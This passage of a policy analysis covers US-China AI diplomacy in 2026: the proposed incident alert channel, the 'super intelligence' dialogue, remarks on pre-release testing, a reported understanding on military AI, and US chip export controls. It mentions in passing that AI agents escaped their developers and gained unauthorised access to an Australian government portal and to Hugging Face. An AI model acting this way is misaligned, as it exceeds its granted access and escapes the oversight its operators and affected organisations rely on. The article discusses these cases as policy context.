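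Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving out export controls made it easier to agree on a channel, but it left unaddressed the main American policy that slows Chinese AI development, which is also one of China's main complaints.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House published its account of the results on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council, its cabinet, confirmed the AI agreement the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical in substance. Both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

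In the American text, the talks are the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the channel is for "SI incidents". The Chinese text uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" instead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The State Council did not use that term in its text.

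The American name makes the agreement sound more ambitious than it is, because the agreement covers AI in general and does not commit anyone to discuss systems far more capable than people. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Both governments treated the New York meeting as the first exchange by calling this one the next.

Neither text mentions loss of control. At the meeting, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly guard against the "misuse or malicious use of AI", which is a different danger, although he also called publicly for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said that future discussions could cover how to respond to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons to armed groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global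 governance* reports this as a possible subject, not an agreed one.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". The commentary appeared a few hours before the White House released its text, but the description was still fair afterwards. The two governments had issued separate announcements rather than a joint document, and neither announcement required them to report any particular kind of incident. Kelly and colleagues nonetheless want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

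Two days before the announcements, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then create a global alert system, Roytburg reports. Trump and Xi instead started with alerts, which was the easiest place to start because an alert system, like the Cold War hotline, needs no inspectors.

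### What the incident channel could do

The channel would be most useful if an AI system escaped in one country and did harm in the other. Something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. If an American agent got into a Chinese government system, a quick warning could help Chinese engineers shut it out and give China's leaders a reason to doubt that the United States had attacked them. The Tsinghua scholar warned in May that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

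Beijing might not believe the warning, however, because a government that had launched a cyberattack might also blame an escaped agent. A warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the other side noticed anything and included technical details that its engineers could confirm. Those details might reveal how the agent worked, so the government sending them would have to decide how much to disclose while the attack was still going on.

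A warning also depends on what companies know and tell their government. A faster channel to Beijing would not have helped in July until OpenAI realised that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* gives the absence of private companies as one reason to doubt that the system would work well.

It is also unclear what kinds of incident the two governments would have to report and what kinds of notification they would have to give, as Berkowitz points out. Bessent originally proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security, but the published texts don't include that condition. The channel may cover other incidents too, or the two sides may only have left the question open.

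The Hugging Face break-in shows why the definition matters. An American official might reasonably decide that one company's agents attacking another company did not concern China, but a Chinese official might still want to know, because a more capable version of the same system could attack targets in China.

A narrow definition would be enough to reduce the risk of mistaken retaliation. A broader one could do more to encourage restraint, because both governments would see the same evidence of how often developers were losing control of their systems. But it would also reveal more about each country's unreleased models. Rival governments will probably start with the narrow definition, if they use the channel at all.

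At best, the channel would limit the damage and, over time, give both governments better evidence of how dangerous AI had become, but it would not prevent the original failure.

### Bessent's speech on testing

On 10 November Bessent spoke at a gala of the National Committee on United States-China Relations in New York. In prepared remarks released by the Treasury and reported in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping people in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* says he described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings, but warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries.

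What Bessent described went further than the September texts, in which the two governments promise only to exchange views, but it was only one side's expectation. It matches two of the Tsinghua scholar's suggestions, exchanges on testing and communication about incidents, so there may be more common ground than the public rivalry suggests. Bessent did not mention the scholar's idea of joint exercises, which would show whether the incident channel worked before anyone needed it.

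Exchanging testing methods does not require either country to let the other test its models. An American laboratory could explain how it looks for signs that a model is resisting correction without showing a Chinese inspector the model or the results. The exchange could still make later checks easier, since inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what a good test was.

Bessent's phrase "before their release" is too narrow. If the two countries discuss only pre-launch tests, their talks will not cover systems that escape while a company is still developing or testing them, as OpenAI's research model did in July.

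### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" but also said, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful."

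Trump's objection doesn't rule out the two governments warning each other, which he had already agreed to do. It is much harder to reconcile with an international body with inspectors or a joint limit on training. In late September, however, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called talks with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the United Nations should have a central role. The two governments could keep meeting for some time without resolving this disagreement, since they can exchange information without agreeing on global rules.

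The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

Under the first rule, a ship's computer could not shoot down an incoming missile without a person's approval, but under the second it probably could, as long as nobody considered that a major action. Later in the interview Bessent spoke only of major operations, so he may have meant the second, narrower rule.

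VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. This is a reason to treat Bessent's account with caution, especially since the White House had said in September that both sides accepted the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese text then did not use it. At the same gathering, Trump, Xi and the president of Russia did issue a joint statement on nuclear risks, energy supplies and UN reform, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Bessent's account is still plausible, because the rule he described resembles what Xi has been saying in public.

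Even a written rule would need to define human involvement, because a commander who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision but exercises little oversight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

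Unlike the Lima statement, the Shenzhen understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both are about what governments allow AI to do, so neither would stop a system that had escaped its operators and was acting without permission.

### Chip restrictions in the same week

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

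This was the only step around the Shenzhen summit that would directly restrain anyone's AI development, and China had not agreed to it. It may protect the American lead, but it does not require American companies to use any of that lead to work on safety. Bessent described a different aim, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

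Chinese officials can fairly conclude that Washington wants restraint mainly from China. American officials can answer that they have not broken the September agreement, because it never covered chips. Both are right, which is a problem for a dialogue that leaves out chips. Brookings says the two governments need to settle how the talks relate to chip controls, along with questions about open-source models and Chinese access to American models.

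Bessent may also find it hard to settle the question himself, because he leads the dialogue but the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, controls chip exports. Bessent earlier spoke of differences between their departments over chips, though he played these down after Shenzhen.

### Is the channel working?

The two governments appear not to have announced that the channel is in operation. As of 4 December, they had not publicly named the offices that would run it or said how quickly one side must answer the other. Officials are probably still setting it up. Secrecy might explain some of the missing information, but a government has little reason to hide the existence of a channel it has already said it will create.

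The September texts called for another exchange in the dialogue by the end of November, but neither government appears to have confirmed that one took place. Officials may have discussed AI on the sidelines in Shenzhen, since Bessent travelled there with Trump and had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

Bessent and He are better matched than the delegations in Geneva were, because both are senior and they already negotiate with each other about trade. Bessent has called himself "the person who manages the relationship with China on AI", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But neither man runs an agency that specialises in AI safety, and a warning about an escaped AI system would have to reach someone who could understand it, at any hour. There is also some risk that the two governments will trade concessions on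 AI for concessions on tariffs and soya beans.

The more hopeful analysts ask for little at this stage. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, considered the New York meeting a success because both sides had promised to continue talking, and he expected substantive results only once they trusted each other. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thinks practical cooperation is possible alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without official talks.

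Chen's order may take too long, because AI may advance a good deal before the two governments trust each other. They need some protection against accidents precisely because they lack that trust. Xiao's view fits the record better, since the September agreement came only weeks after American agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models. But continued talks are only modest evidence of progress. The Geneva meeting also raised expectations of further talks, and none followed for two years.

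The channel between the two armed forces is more developed than the AI dialogue. Their officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In Shanghai they reviewed how well each side had followed existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI dialogue has no comparable rules to review.

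Even the two militaries find it difficult to reach new agreements. After Xi's September visit, Beijing revealed that they were working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times reports that they had still not finished it by November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. An agreement on AI incidents would raise harder questions, because the people who first notice an accident will probably work for a company rather than the military.

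Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of their tariff truce.
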